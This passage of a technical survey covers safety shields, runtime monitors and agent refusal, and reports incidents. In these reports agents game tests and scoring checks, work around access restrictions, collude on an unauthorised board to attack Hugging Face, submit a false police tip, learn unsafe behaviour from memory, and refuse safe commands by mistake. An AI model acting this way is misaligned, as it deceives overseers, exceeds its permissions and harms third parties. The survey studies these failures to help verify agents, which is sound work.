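Delgrange also suggests that a language model could help when the agent meets something new. The language model would write a new environment model as a program and correct it using counterexamples from a model checker. In the warehouse example, a blocked corridor makes part of the specification impossible to satisfy, so the language model revises the specification too. Such revisions could be useful for a delivery route, but an agent that can rewrite its specification can pass the check by weakening what it has to prove.

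### What the checks assume about the real environment

Each method needs something to be true that the check itself can't establish.

| Method | Assumption about the real environment |
|---|---|
| Gordon's re-verification | The other agents follow the plans in the joint model, and each agent correctly observes the actions that its plan depends on |
| Stringer's learned descriptions | Sensor reports are accurate, and recent effects of an action are a good guide to its next effect |
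| Fulton and Platzer's candidate models | At least one candidate is accurate |
| Ranges from Hoeffding's inequality | The model has the right states, and observations are independent with fixed probabilities |
| Safe policy improvement | The set of plausible models includes the real environment |
| Delgrange's recalibration | The agent can tell how far its model is from the real environment, including where it has little data |

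Hostile peer agents make these assumptions especially doubtful. A crew that behaves harmlessly until the vehicle has collected enough data can produce a narrow range around the wrong probability, and more data of the same kind would make the range even narrower.

Some properties depend less on the environment than others. After the vehicle learns to expect pings after dark, designers could have it recheck whether pings together with engine noise always lead it to believe a hostile vessel is near. The checker would supply every combination of perceptions, including both sounds at night, and would find that the property fails. It could do this without any information about the research ship that caused the pings.

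A check that the vehicle always stays away from hostile vessels would be less reliable, because it would have to use the learned model, in which pings at night are harmless, to predict where those vessels are. The vehicle could pass this check and still stay within reach of a vessel hunting for it.

Rejecting the new model, which failed the safety check, doesn't solve the vehicle's problem either. The pings it has heard from the research ship contradict the old model, and it would still have to decide what to do when it next heard one.

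## Limits on goals and actions that learning cannot change

Checking an agent again after every change takes time and data, and the result may come too late to help. Designers can instead put a smaller component between the learning part of the agent and the motors to enforce a few limits, and verify only that component. The agent can then revise its models, goal rules and plans without invalidating the proof.

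Limits on an agent's goals and actions work only if learning cannot change the limits or the information they depend on. Suppose a fixed rule forbids an underwater vehicle from coming within 500 metres of a hostile vessel. If the vehicle's learned peer model decides which vessels are hostile, a vehicle that has learned to treat pings as harmless can approach a vessel that is hunting it, and the component that enforces the rule will detect no violation. A rule to stay 500 metres from every vessel would not depend on the peer model, but the vehicle would also have to detour around fishing boats.

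### Limiting goals and limiting actions

A limit on goals applies when the agent chooses what to pursue. Let G_ok be the set of goals the operator permits, and let g_safe be a default goal, such as returning to the safe point. In Cox's notation, the limited agent's next goal is:

g′ = β(s, g) if β(s, g) ∈ G_ok, and g_safe otherwise

A limit on actions applies each time the agent is about to act. It permits a set of actions A_ok(s) in each state s and blocks all others, whatever goal they serve.

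Suppose the underwater vehicle must stay 500 metres from every vessel, and its permitted goals are to survey, report, retreat and return. The table shows two invented cases.

| What the vehicle does | Limit on goals | Limit on actions |
|---|---|---|
| Surveys its region by a route that passes 200 metres from an anchored ship | Missed | Caught |
| Forms the goal of following a fishing boat, and trails it for three days at 600 metres | Caught | Missed |

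The survey case has an acceptable goal but an unacceptable route. When the vehicle trails the boat, each movement is safe, but the operator never asked it to watch a fishing crew.

A limit on goals also depends on what each goal allows the agent to do. If the agent can learn new ways to carry out a survey, it might learn one that involves trailing boats while still pursuing a permitted goal.

The disaster-response system in Aha's survey has guarantees about actions but not about goals. For example, a vehicle that lacks the fuel to carry out a command switches to a contingency behavior such as landing.

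### Directives in R-HTN

R-HTN, a planner by Muñoz-Avila and colleagues, enforces limits through directives. Each directive is a function δ that takes a state and returns "true" if the state breaks the limit:

δ: S → {True, False}

For example, a directive might return "true" whenever a drone is inside a certain hazard zone. The planner only needs to be able to evaluate a directive and doesn't reason about its purpose.

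A hierarchical task network (HTN) planner breaks a task into simpler tasks until it reaches actions the agent can take. For example, it might break "reach the far corner" into "move up one square" and "reach the far corner from there". R-HTN carries out each action as soon as it chooses it, then observes the result, so it can respond if a hazard moves.

Before each action a, the planner makes up to two checks:

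1. It evaluates every directive in the current state s. If any δ(s) is true, a repair procedure changes the list of tasks.
2. If the current state breaks no directive, the planner predicts the next state a(s). If any δ(a(s)) is true, a second repair procedure changes the list before the agent moves.

After a repair, the planner repeats the checks on the new list. In the main test domain, the repair procedure considers only moves that break no directive, and picks the one that ends closest to the destination g:

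choose a in A(s) to minimise dist(a(s), g)

A(s) is the set of safe moves, and dist counts squares along the grid. The agent keeps its goal and changes only its route. Earlier agents of this kind used goal-driven autonomy and would have formulated a new goal instead.

Muñoz-Avila and colleagues compared this adaptive agent with two others. A compliant agent ignored the directives, while a nonadaptive agent stopped and waited for a new command whenever continuing would break one. In each episode, five agents started from the same square of a 20-by-20 grid, and a simulated operator sent each to a different destination. The grid contained ten two-by-two hazard zones, which could disappear and reappear elsewhere. The researchers varied the probability of these moves from 0 to 50 per cent per time step and ran 100 episodes at each setting.

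| Agents | Goals reached, out of 5 | Violations per episode |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive | 4 to 4.5 | 0 |
| Compliant | 2 to 3 | 4 to 6 |
| Nonadaptive | 2 to 2.5 | 0 |

The adaptive agents missed some goals because a hazard zone covered the destination, or because they ran out of energy on a detour.

The scoring partly explains why the compliant agents reached so few goals. Each agent had 38 energy points. An ordinary step used 1 point, but a step into, within or out of a hazard zone used 20. Entering and leaving a zone used 40 points, more than an agent had, so a compliant agent that entered one usually got stuck. If crossing a zone had used little energy, the compliant agents would have reached more goals, and obeying the directives might have been a disadvantage.

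The absence of violations follows from three features of the simulation:

- every move has exactly the effect the planner predicts
- a hazard zone never appears on top of an agent
- gaps between the zones always leave a way round.

An agent that starts on a safe square can stay there or move to another safe square, and no zone can appear on top of it, so checking one step ahead is enough to keep it safe indefinitely. It was unclear how many goals the agents would still reach, which the experiment measured for this grid.

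At sea, none of the three features is certain. If each move beside a hazard had a 5 per cent chance of carrying the vehicle into it, ten such moves would have a 40 per cent chance of causing at least one violation. Muñoz-Avila and colleagues believe that R-HTN could handle uncertain moves by avoiding any action that might break a directive. They leave to future research the case where designers accept a small probability of a violation. They also note that an agent would have to check further ahead if it couldn't retrace its steps.

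Directives can also conflict, as a drone might have to enter a hazard zone to avoid a crash. If several directives are broken at once, R-HTN picks one arbitrarily to repair, so designers can't predict which limit it will give up.

### Shields that look further ahead

A car travelling towards a cliff at 30 metres per second needs 75 metres to stop if its brakes slow it by 6 metres per second each second. If it checks only where it will be one second later, it detects the danger 30 metres from the edge, which is too late. A limit on actions therefore has to block any action that makes a later violation unavoidable.

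Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, do this with a shield. They designed it for reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. The designers build the shield before learning starts:

1. They write the safety requirement in temporal logic.
2. They describe the environment in a coarse model, which lists what could happen after each action.
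3. A program combines the two into a game, in which the environment can do anything the model permits.
4. The program finds the winning region, which contains every state from which the agent can stay safe whatever the environment does.
5. The shield permits only actions that are certain to keep the agent in the winning region.

One of their examples is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres and must never overflow or run dry. Up to 1 litre flows out each second, and 1 to 2 litres flow in when the valve is open. To limit wear, the valve must stay open or closed for at least three seconds after each change. Opening it can add up to 6 litres before it can close again, so the shield forbids opening it when the tank holds more than 93 litres. The game has 602 states, and computing the shield took less than a second.

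The learning agent must learn how to heat the water efficiently. The shield doesn't need a model of how energy use depends on the water level, because energy use doesn't affect whether the tank overflows.

A shield can give the agent a list of safe actions to choose from, or it can check the agent's choice and replace any unsafe action. Replacement works even if the agent has finished learning and was not designed to have a shield. The shield must stay in place after training, because the agent may never have learned to avoid the actions that the shield replaced.

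Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the agent never breaks the requirement as long as the environment behaves as the model allows. They also prove that the shield blocks an action only if some environment that fits the model could then lead to a violation whatever the agent did next. In tests on grid worlds, a simulated car, a video game and the water tank, the shielded agents committed no violations and performed at least as well as unshielded ones.

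Like a synthesised controller's guarantee, the shield's holds only while the environment matches the model. If something unforeseen happens, the shield may stop blocking actions, so designers need a runtime monitor to detect the mismatch and a fallback for the agent to use.

Guaranteeing safety can also be impractical. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Koenighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) describes probabilistic shields, which permit an action if the agent can still keep the risk of a violation below a threshold for a set number of steps. Such a shield doesn't count the risks the agent has already taken. Suppose the limit is 10 per cent over four steps, and the agent's preferred action carries a risk of 8 per cent. The shield permits that action at every step, because the agent could always choose safer actions afterwards. An agent that takes it four times has a 28 per cent chance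 of a violation.

A shield also can't easily make an agent finish its task. It can stop a drone from draining the battery it needs to reach its destination, but if the drone hovers safely instead of going there, there is no clear moment for the shield to intervene. Similarly, an underwater vehicle that learned to wait at its safe point wouldn't break any limit on its actions.

### Handing control to a trusted controller

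The Simplex design, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, has two complete controllers. An advanced controller, which may be too complex to verify, normally runs the system. A simpler, verified controller can always keep the system safe if it takes over in time. A decision module, also verified, switches to the simpler controller while that controller can still keep the system safe. Simplex and shields are both forms of runtime assurance. A shield usually corrects one action at a time, while Simplex hands over control until the danger has passed.

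The main difficulty is deciding when to switch to the simpler controller, which only has to drive the underwater vehicle straight back. If the current reaches at most 1 metre per second, the vehicle can meet its hypothetical 20-minute return requirement from up to 1,200 metres away. But it can move outwards at up to 3 metres per second with the current behind it, so the module has to switch before 1,200 metres to allow for the distance the vehicle could cover before the next check.

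| Time between checks | Distance the vehicle could cover | Distance at which the module must switch |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 30 m | 1,170 m |
| 60 seconds | 180 m | 1,020 m |
| 120 seconds | 360 m | 840 m |

If the far edge of the survey region is 1,000 metres away, the vehicle can still finish the survey with a module that checks every minute, but not with one that checks every two minutes.

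What the vehicle has learned about fuel, pings or nets does not affect these distances. Even if the advanced controller is badly wrong, the vehicle will still turn back in time. This holds only if the current stays below 1 metre per second, nothing blocks the way back, and the safe point is in fact safe.

Stopping or surfacing is easier to verify than returning, but it can carry its own risks. Aha reports that the US Navy lost four underwater vehicles, worth a million dollars in total, during a 2010 exercise and found them only after an intense search.

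### Shields that adjust to what the agent learns

A fixed shield has to assume the worst about anything its designers don't know. Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, let the shield relax as the agent gathers evidence, using a proof that covers every stage. One of their examples is a train that must stop before a certain point on the track. Its brakes may be weaker than their setting suggests. If the controller commands an acceleration u, the train's actual acceleration is:

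a = θu + φ

The numbers θ and φ are unknown, but the shield has a lower bound for θ and an upper bound for φ. With the brakes set to B, the train is certain to slow down at a rate of at least:

b = (lower bound on θ) × B − (upper bound on φ)

A train travelling at speed v then needs a distance of at most v²/(2b) to stop. The shield lets the train accelerate only if it could still stop in time afterwards. The table gives invented figures for a train travelling at 30 metres per second with B = 1 metre per second squared.

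| Stage | Lower bound on θ | Upper bound on φ | Stopping distance the shield assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.60 | 0.10 | 900 m |
| After some measurements | 0.80 | 0.05 | 600 m |
| After many measurements | 0.90 | 0.02 | 511 m |

Measurements contain random errors, so any new bound could be wrong. Feng and colleagues give the agent a safety budget ε, and each statistical estimate uses part of it. They prove that the train stays safe with probability at least 1 − ε. Once the budget is used up, the bounds stop changing, but the guarantee still holds.

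The agent can learn which measurements to combine and when to use its budget. The system hides the measured values from the agent and uses each measurement only once, so that the agent cannot select measurements that happen to make the brakes look strong. Learning can therefore affect how quickly the shield relaxes, but not whether each relaxation is statistically sound.

In four simulated case studies, the shielded agents never crashed, while the unshielded agents reached unsafe states during training and, in all but one of the environments, after training as well. Agents whose shields could not adapt performed worse in every study.

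The train's guarantee depends on θ and φ staying the same. The shield only ever tightens its bounds, so if the brakes wore down after the measurements, it would keep using their earlier strength. Feng and colleagues handle changes in the track's slope by limiting how quickly the slope can vary. The shield's estimate then becomes more conservative as the train moves away from where it took a measurement. Designers could handle brake wear similarly if they knew how fast it can happen.

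*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) describes a system whose designers have less information. They know which states can follow each action, but not how likely each one is. The system estimates a range for each probability and recalculates the shield every 1,000 episodes, using the worst case in each range. The shield permits an action if the agent can then stay safe for 100 steps with a probability of at least 95 per cent. If no action qualifies, it permits the safest action and any that are almost as safe.

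Shielded agents were tested in five simulated environments, with 100 repetitions of each. In four of them, the final shielded agents had an unsafe episode at most 4.5 per cent of the time. Without a shield, the rate was 40.1 per cent in one of these environments and 99.2 per cent in another. In the fifth environment, where an aircraft had to avoid another that changed altitude at random, the rate with the shield was 8.3 per cent.

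Worst-case estimates did not always make the agent safer. In the aircraft environment, the agent first found an imperfect route and flew it often, which narrowed the estimated ranges there. Other routes looked more dangerous because the agent had little data about them, so the shield kept the agent on the first route even if a safer one existed.

The number of steps the shield looks ahead also matters. In the "gravity" environment, the agent earns rewards by visiting checkpoints near a gravity well that can drag it in. In the "crossroads" environment, it chooses between a safe road and a more rewarding one with a small risk at each of 100 steps.

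| Steps the shield looks ahead | Unsafe episodes, gravity | Reward, gravity | Unsafe episodes, crossroads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 47.1% | 24.61 | 40.1% |
| 25 | 21.5% | 22.16 | 40.1% |
| 50 | 13.2% | 19.36 | 40.1% |
| 100 | 4.0% | 8.27 | 0.0% |
| 200 | 1.5% | 1.24 | 0.0% |

At the crossroads, even a shield with a 75-step lookahead let the agent take the dangerous road, because the risk over those steps stayed within the limit. In the gravity environment, a longer lookahead made the agent safer, but the agent lost almost all its reward.

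In 5 per cent of training steps, on average, these agents also bypassed their shields and chose at random from all possible actions. Brorholt and colleagues allowed this because a cautious shield can prevent an agent from collecting the evidence that would show an action to be safe. When the researchers confined exploration to permitted actions, the agents missed more promising routes in two of the environments. These breaches do no damage in a simulator, but an underwater vehicle training this way at sea would break its own limits by design.

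*Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (2025) deals with hidden changes in how a robot moves. Its shield infers these changes during operation and blocks actions when its predictions are too uncertain. It led to fewer safety violations than other methods, including under conditions outside the training range, but did not eliminate them. The shield needs earlier data for training and was tested only in simulation.

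### What the shield's model has to get right

The main objection to shields is that they still need a correct model of what is dangerous, even though the agent learns because its designers could not model the environment fully. Alshiekh and colleagues call this need the main downside of their approach, and argue that it is unavoidable if the safety of an action depends on the situation.

They and other supporters of shields reply that this model can be much smaller than the agent's. According to Koenighofer and colleagues, a shield that keeps a delivery drone from crashing can ignore the temperature and the delivery address. If the underwater vehicle's full model contained 20 yes-or-no facts and its shield needed only six, the shield's model would have 64 states instead of over a million. Engineers could inspect all 64 by hand and base the six facts on simple instruments, such as a depth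 gauge, instead of a learned classifier.

This answers the objection that verification takes too much computation well, but only partly answers the objection that the model may be wrong. A small model can leave out fishing nets as easily as a large one can. Leaving out a fact also means assuming that it doesn't affect safety. For example, temperature might not affect where a drone can fly, but a cold battery could run out before the drone lands. Koenighofer and colleagues add that a shield can prevent a drone from entering a state marked "collision", but can't ensure that the drone's vision system recognises an obstacle.

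Designers also can't build the shield unless a safe action exists. When none does, Koenighofer and colleagues say the practical solution is to lower the safety requirement if possible. They recommend a fallback for an agent that ends up outside the winning region, such as braking, landing or taking the safest available action. For the underwater vehicle, the right fallback depends on what has gone wrong, as with the net and the current, and surfacing to call for help could reveal it to a hostile vessel. Designers who choose a fixed fallback have to decide which of these dangers matters most before they know which one the vehicle will meet.

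### Agents that refuse a command

An agent with a limit that always holds must sometimes refuse its operator's commands. Muñoz-Avila and colleagues compare their agents to guide dogs, which learn to refuse a command to step into a busy road. The dog still wants to get its owner across, but waits until it is safe.

Refusal can make an agent safer because the operator may be distracted or lack information. According to Aha, an agent may object because it has evidence that the plan will fail, recognises that someone is in danger, or sees an ethical problem with the command. In a second experiment with R-HTN, a simulated player sent a game character to collect gold from a grid that contained monsters. Compliant characters fought any monster in their way and died in more than half the episodes. Adaptive characters walked around the monsters, refused the task if a monster was standing on the gold,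 and never died.

In both R-HTN experiments, the agents had accurate information about the hazards, so they never refused a command because of a false belief. An agent that learns could often make this mistake, even if its judgement is usually right. Suppose that 1 per cent of an operator's commands are dangerous, and that the agent correctly classifies 95 per cent of both dangerous and safe commands. The table shows how it would respond to 10,000 commands.

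| | Agent refuses | Agent obeys |
|---|---|---|
| 100 dangerous commands | 95 | 5 |
| 9,900 safe commands | 495 | 9,405 |

The agent prevents 95 dangerous actions, but 84 per cent of its refusals are mistakes. This may be acceptable if a refusal only delays a survey, but it is much worse if the command was urgent.

In another hypothetical extension of the Chesapeake Bay trial, the vehicle meets several hostile vessels that switch off their engines to listen for it. It wrongly infers that all silent vessels are hostile. The operator then orders it to surface beside a drifting boat and relay the position of the people aboard to rescuers. The vehicle refuses because the boat's engine is off. A fixed directive to avoid hostile vessels would make this worse, because the operator might not be able to override the refusal.

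Muñoz-Avila and colleagues cite three requirements that Mirsky, Shapiro and Rahwan proposed for agents that disobey. The agent should explain its refusal, have defensible reasons for it, and let the user override it. R-HTN doesn't yet include these features. An override would let the operator correct the vehicle's mistake about the drifting boat, but it would also let a distracted operator send a drone into restricted airspace after the drone had refused to go.

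Designers could make the vehicle's response to an order depend on the evidence for its objection. If a battery gauge shows that the vehicle can't complete a task and return, the vehicle could refuse. If the objection rests on something the vehicle has learned, it could instead report the belief and the number of encounters behind it, then ask the operator to confirm the order. An operator who read "silent vessels are hostile, based on four encounters" would have a good reason to insist on the order.

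This arrangement requires time and a working communication link. If the vehicle is out of contact when it concludes that an earlier order has become dangerous, nobody can confirm the order or override the refusal. Designers must therefore decide before launch which learned beliefs, if any, can justify abandoning an order.

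## Language-model agents that form subgoals and learn from memory

Most of the agents described so far keep their goal rules and environment models in separate parts that engineers can read, but language-model agents don't. A large language model is a neural network trained on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next. A language-model agent is a program that calls such a model repeatedly. It carries out the actions the model proposes, such as running a command or opening a web page, and adds the results to the model's next input.

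### How such an agent fits the goal loop

Suppose a user asks a coding agent to make a program pass its tests. The agent divides the work into the subgoals of running the tests, finding the fault, and correcting the code. One test fails because a library is missing, so the agent adds a subgoal that nobody assigned, which is to install the library. In Cox's notation, this is a transformation that adds a subgoal. The agent could also decide that the test is wrong and rewrite it, which would satisfy the user's request as worded but defeat its purpose.

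An agent that adds, drops and reorders subgoals in this way is a goal-reasoning agent, although a user usually sets its main goal. The table compares this kind of agent with goal-driven autonomy.

| Part of the loop | What a language-model agent does | Where the match fails |
|---|---|---|
| Expectations | May predict a result in its written reasoning | Often writes no prediction, so there is nothing to compare with the result |
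| Discrepancy detection | Reads an error message or a surprising result | No separate detector checks every result |
| Explanation generation | Writes down a likely cause | No search tests the cause against earlier observations |
| Goal formulation | Writes down a next step | Has no goal rules that an engineer can inspect |
| Goal management | Keeps a to-do list, or relies on the text so far | Can lose a goal when new text pushes out the old |

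The most serious gap for verification is that a language-model agent has no environment model. A goal-driven autonomy agent plans with one, a transition function γ that a model checker can search. A language-model agent can also receive any text as input, so its designers can't list its possible perceptions as Dennis and colleagues did for their agents.

It is also hard to determine what a language-model agent believes. Akinrele, Penchala and colleagues (2026) report in *A Taxonomy of Cognitive Capability Gaps in Generative and Agentic AI* that language models often revise their beliefs shallowly and inconsistently, and that updating one belief may not update related ones. For example, an agent might accept that a folder has become public and still carry out its earlier plan to store passwords there.

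Akinrele and colleagues also argue that current agents depend on goals set from outside and can't maintain their own over long periods. The first point is generally right, but the second fits poorly with a July 2026 incident in which hundreds of agents spent days on projects that no person had given them.

### Recovering an environment model from the agent's choices

An agent with no explicit environment model may still have an implicit one. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that any agent that is good enough at a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned how its environment behaves. They also show how to reconstruct that knowledge from the agent's choices.

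The theorem concerns the probability P that a given action in one state leads to a given next state. It assumes that:

- the environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions
- some sequence of actions leads from any state to any other
- the probabilities never change
- the agent observes the whole state.

The agent receives a goal, which is either a sequence of up to n subgoals or a choice between several such sequences. Its failure rate δ measures how far it falls short of the best possible agent. If the best agent achieves a goal 80 per cent of the time and δ = 0.1, this agent must achieve it at least 72 per cent of the time.

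An agent's choices can reveal probabilities. Suppose, for example, that the current sweeps an underwater vehicle off course on 30 per cent of crossings. Before its next 100 crossings, the vehicle must commit to one of two ways to succeed, either being swept off course at most k times or more than k times. A capable vehicle picks "more than k" if k is 10 and "at most k" if k is 50. It switches when k is near 30, which reveals the probability. The method uses only the agent's choices, so it works even if the model's internal numbers are secret.

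A less capable agent may switch in slightly the wrong place. The reconstructed probability P̂ therefore has an error, which the theorem limits:

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

The table gives this limit for an agent with δ = 0.1.

| Subgoals in the longest goals | Greatest error if P = 0.5 | Greatest error if P = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.236 | 0.047 |
| 101 | 0.075 | 0.015 |
| 1,001 | 0.024 | 0.005 |
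| 10,001 | 0.007 | 0.001 |

When goals have 101 subgoals, the error in the estimated probability of a one-in-a-hundred event can be larger than the probability itself, so the reconstructed model could leave the event out. Rare transitions may matter most for safety, but Richens and colleagues acknowledge that an imperfect agent need not have learned about them.

A second theorem covers agents that care only about the immediate result of their next action. Such an agent can choose perfectly without any knowledge of the probabilities, so its choices reveal nothing about them.

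The researchers tried a simplified version of the method on agents in random environments with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem gave no useful limit. The method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, which shrank as the agents learned to achieve longer goals.

### Whether a reconstructed model would help verification

A reconstructed model could supply the γ that a model checker needs. Richens and colleagues point out that several safety proposals depend on an accurate model of the environment, which people may fail to build for the settings where capable agents work. Their method would work better on more capable agents, which are the ones designers most need it for.

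But the assumptions exclude much of what makes these agents hard to verify. An underwater vehicle doesn't observe the whole state of the sea, and a language-model agent sees only the files and pages it opens. The requirement that any state be reachable from any other rules out permanent damage, such as deleting the only copy of a file. The probabilities also have to stay the same, and the result describes the agent only as it was when queried, so designers would have to repeat the process after the agent learns.

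The size of the environment is another obstacle. The test environments had 20 states and five actions, which gives 20 × 5 × 20 = 2,000 possible transitions. An environment described by 20 yes-or-no facts, with the same five actions, has about 5.5 trillion. Richens and colleagues leave scalable methods to future work.

The theorem also recovers facts about the real environment, but to predict a bad choice, designers need to know the agent's mistaken beliefs. The same method would recover those beliefs if the agent acted almost optimally according to its own model. An agent that updates one belief and forgets related ones may not be consistent enough for this to work.

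Even a perfect environment model leaves out the agent's goals, which the theorem takes as given. Such a model would predict what happens if the coding agent rewrites the test, but not whether the agent will decide to rewrite it. Checking the goal function β requires both predictions.

Richens and colleagues also conclude that where an accurate model cannot be learned before deployment, an agent is not guaranteed to succeed at long tasks, so it will have to do some of its learning online. Designers can therefore guarantee the least beforehand in the settings that most need online learning.

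### How safety changes as agents gain experience

Language-model agents can carry lessons forward in notes, in programs they write and store for later use, or in the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, tested whether this makes agents less safe. They describe an agent by the parts that can change:

θ = (model, memory, tools, workflow)

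The workflow is the order in which the agent calls its model and combines the answers. After a task, an update rule f takes the record of what the agent did, τ, and the feedback it received, r, and produces the next version of the agent:

θ′ = f(θ, τ, r)

Designers usually choose f to improve the agent's performance. Nothing in the formula preserves a safety property.

In one test of memory, the coding agent SE-Agent worked on a set of software problems for three rounds and summarised the strategies from its attempts. The researchers then asked it to write harmful programs, first without these summaries and then with them. In a test of workflow, an optimiser spent 20 rounds improving another agent's coding workflow. The best workflow produced three answers and selected from them. The last column shows the effect of adding a cautionary instruction.

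| | Before | After | After, with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory: harmful requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Memory: harmful requests carried out | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow: harmful requests refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow: harmful requests carried out | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |

The agent refused less often once it had notes in memory, even though the model was unchanged and the notes came from ordinary programming work. In less than half of the cases where it stopped refusing, it produced a harmful program that worked. In the rest, it neither refused nor succeeded. A before-and-after comparison alone can't show whether the content of the notes caused the change or whether any long text about coding would have had the same effect.

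The new workflow also looked harmless, but its selection step could favour more detailed answers, which could do more damage when the request was harmful.

An agent can also learn the wrong goal from its memory. Shao and colleagues wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with a history of past actions and the ratings they had earned. They gave each history to seven models along with a new request. No model acted unsafely without the histories, but with them the models did so in 71.8 per cent of cases on average, by repeating whatever had earned good ratings. In one case, a medical agent with such a history told a user who had been shot to take deep breaths.

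Since the researchers wrote these histories, the test shows what a misleading memory can do, but not how often an agent would build one. In a second version, the memory grew through 100 simulated customer conversations, and the researchers tested the agent with ten requests every ten rounds. Its safety stayed stable and then collapsed at round 60. A few rounds earlier, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and concluded that refunds lead to high ratings.

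The underwater vehicle made a similar mistake when it learned to expect pings after dark, but that was a false belief about the sea. The service agent learned something closer to a goal rule. The rule may have been accurate, since customers tend to like refunds, but the rating was a poor measure of what the business wanted.

Changes to the weights had a more gradual effect. Models that trained on coding problems they had set themselves became steadily less safe over 200 training steps, even when the problems contained nothing harmful. An agent that had trained itself to use a computer no longer routinely refused harmful instructions and began to click on fraudulent websites it used to avoid. Extra safety training afterwards raised one model's rate of safe responses only from 59.5 to 62.75 per cent, still below its original level.

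The two patterns require different checks. Tests at regular intervals can reveal a slow decline, but the service agent would have passed a test at round 50, shortly before it failed. To catch a sudden change, designers would have to test the agent whenever it stores a new lesson, or at least before it acts on one.

Stored tools create their own risks. Shao and colleagues gave eight models 25 pairs of tasks. The first task in each pair was harmless and led the agent to write a tool, such as a program that unpacks archives. The second was similar but contained a security risk, such as an archive from an untrustworthy source. On average, the agents handled the second task unsafely 65.5 per cent of the time. The rate ranged from 56 per cent for the best model to 76 per cent for the worst.

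The tool was flawed in 34.5 per cent of cases. In another 31 per cent, the tool was sound but the agent used it without a necessary precaution. Checking a tool only when the agent stores it would therefore miss almost half of the unsafe results, even if the check found every flaw. Shao and colleagues propose a second check whenever the agent uses the tool in a new setting, but they didn't test either check.

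The tests used models from 2025, so the rates may not hold for current ones. In several tests, another language model judged which responses were unsafe. The results are good evidence that ordinary improvement can weaken an agent's limits, but weaker evidence of how often this happens outside a laboratory.

### Two incidents involving unforeseen subgoals

In July 2026, OpenAI set tens of thousands of agents to work on cybersecurity tasks. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them communicated on an unauthorised message board. About 700 then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, reconstructs what happened from the agents' messages and about 1,300 records of their actions and reasoning.

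Some of the tasks were impossible by mistake. Agents that couldn't complete them quickly found another way to get a passing score, but they believed that the scoring program would also check how they had reached their answers. Hundreds of agents therefore worked on deceiving this check, which, as METR understands it, OpenAI had not built. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked.

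Each new subgoal served the one before it, and together they led to an attack nobody had asked for. The agents formed several of these subgoals because of a false belief about their environment. A goal-driven autonomy agent can fail in the same way, but engineers could look up the belief and the rule that used it.

Other agents also influenced which subgoals an agent adopted. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 per cent soon joined in, though some may have taken part only briefly. METR found that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task. They joined because they thought it would help the group's research and were generally inclined to help their peers. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. Nine of 30 randomly sampled agents had received work that traced back to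 a single coordinating agent.

The 90 per cent figure doesn't apply to all of OpenAI's agents. Those that discovered the board were often already looking for a way to cheat. Many also ran on the same model, so some might have made the same choice without any encouragement. The agents' written reasoning supports peer influence as an explanation, but METR's records don't include a comparison group of agents that each faced the same opportunity alone.

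The incident provides little evidence about online learning. The board worked as a shared memory, because new agents could read what earlier agents had discovered. But some agents were already trying to cheat before they found the board, so they had not learned that aim from it. The investigation didn't cover how the behavior arose during training.

The second set of cases comes from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of unintended action. In two of them, Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. One involved data that required payment or an access token, and the other involved limits in the tool Claude used to fetch web pages. Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal effects in the real world and were much less severe than security incidents it had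 reported earlier.

A restriction can be a discrepancy. In these cases Claude treated it as a fault in the plan and looked for another route to the same goal, when the operator would have wanted it to defer or abandon the goal. An agent may not be able to tell from an "access denied" error which response is right, since broken systems also produce such messages.

Another case is closer to goal formulation in the strict sense. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that on July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5 had the job of inventing example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carrying them out. One page described an unsolved murder and included a police form for tips, and the model submitted a made-up tip. The Philadelphia police said the tip ended up as spam and never went to investigators, but they called the delay in detecting and reporting it unacceptable.

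Here the operator had asked the agent to choose its own goals, and it chose one that its instructions had failed to exclude. A single run on an unfamiliar page is enough to explain this, without any lessons from earlier runs, so the case is not evidence that learning makes agents choose worse goals.

### Instructions and enforced rules

Designers can ask a model to respect a limit or have a separate program enforce it. Shao and colleagues mostly measured fixes of the first kind. To reduce the harm from memory, they told agents to treat past experience as a reference and decide for themselves. This recovered only about 28 per cent of the lost refusals (see the earlier table).

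A safety instruction worked better when agents were considering whether to add software from the internet to their tools. The researchers made 371 samples by hiding malicious code in copies of eight popular projects. The most careful of six models refused only 7.3 per cent of them. When instructed to assess each project's safety and reject unsafe ones, the same model refused 69 per cent. That is a large improvement, but if each decision is independent, an agent with that refusal rate has only a 16 per cent chance of rejecting five malicious projects in a row.

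Requests also depend on the model's judgement, which learning may already have changed. A separate program that checks every command, as a shield does, avoids this problem if the agent can't edit the program, but it enforces only the rules someone wrote.

The false police tip shows how a written list of prohibited actions can miss a harmful one. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the instructions told Claude not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but they did not forbid submitting forms in general. A program that enforced the same list could easily have allowed the tip, unless it could recognise a false tip as destructive. A rule against submitting any form would have stopped the tip but also blocked many harmless searches and bookings.

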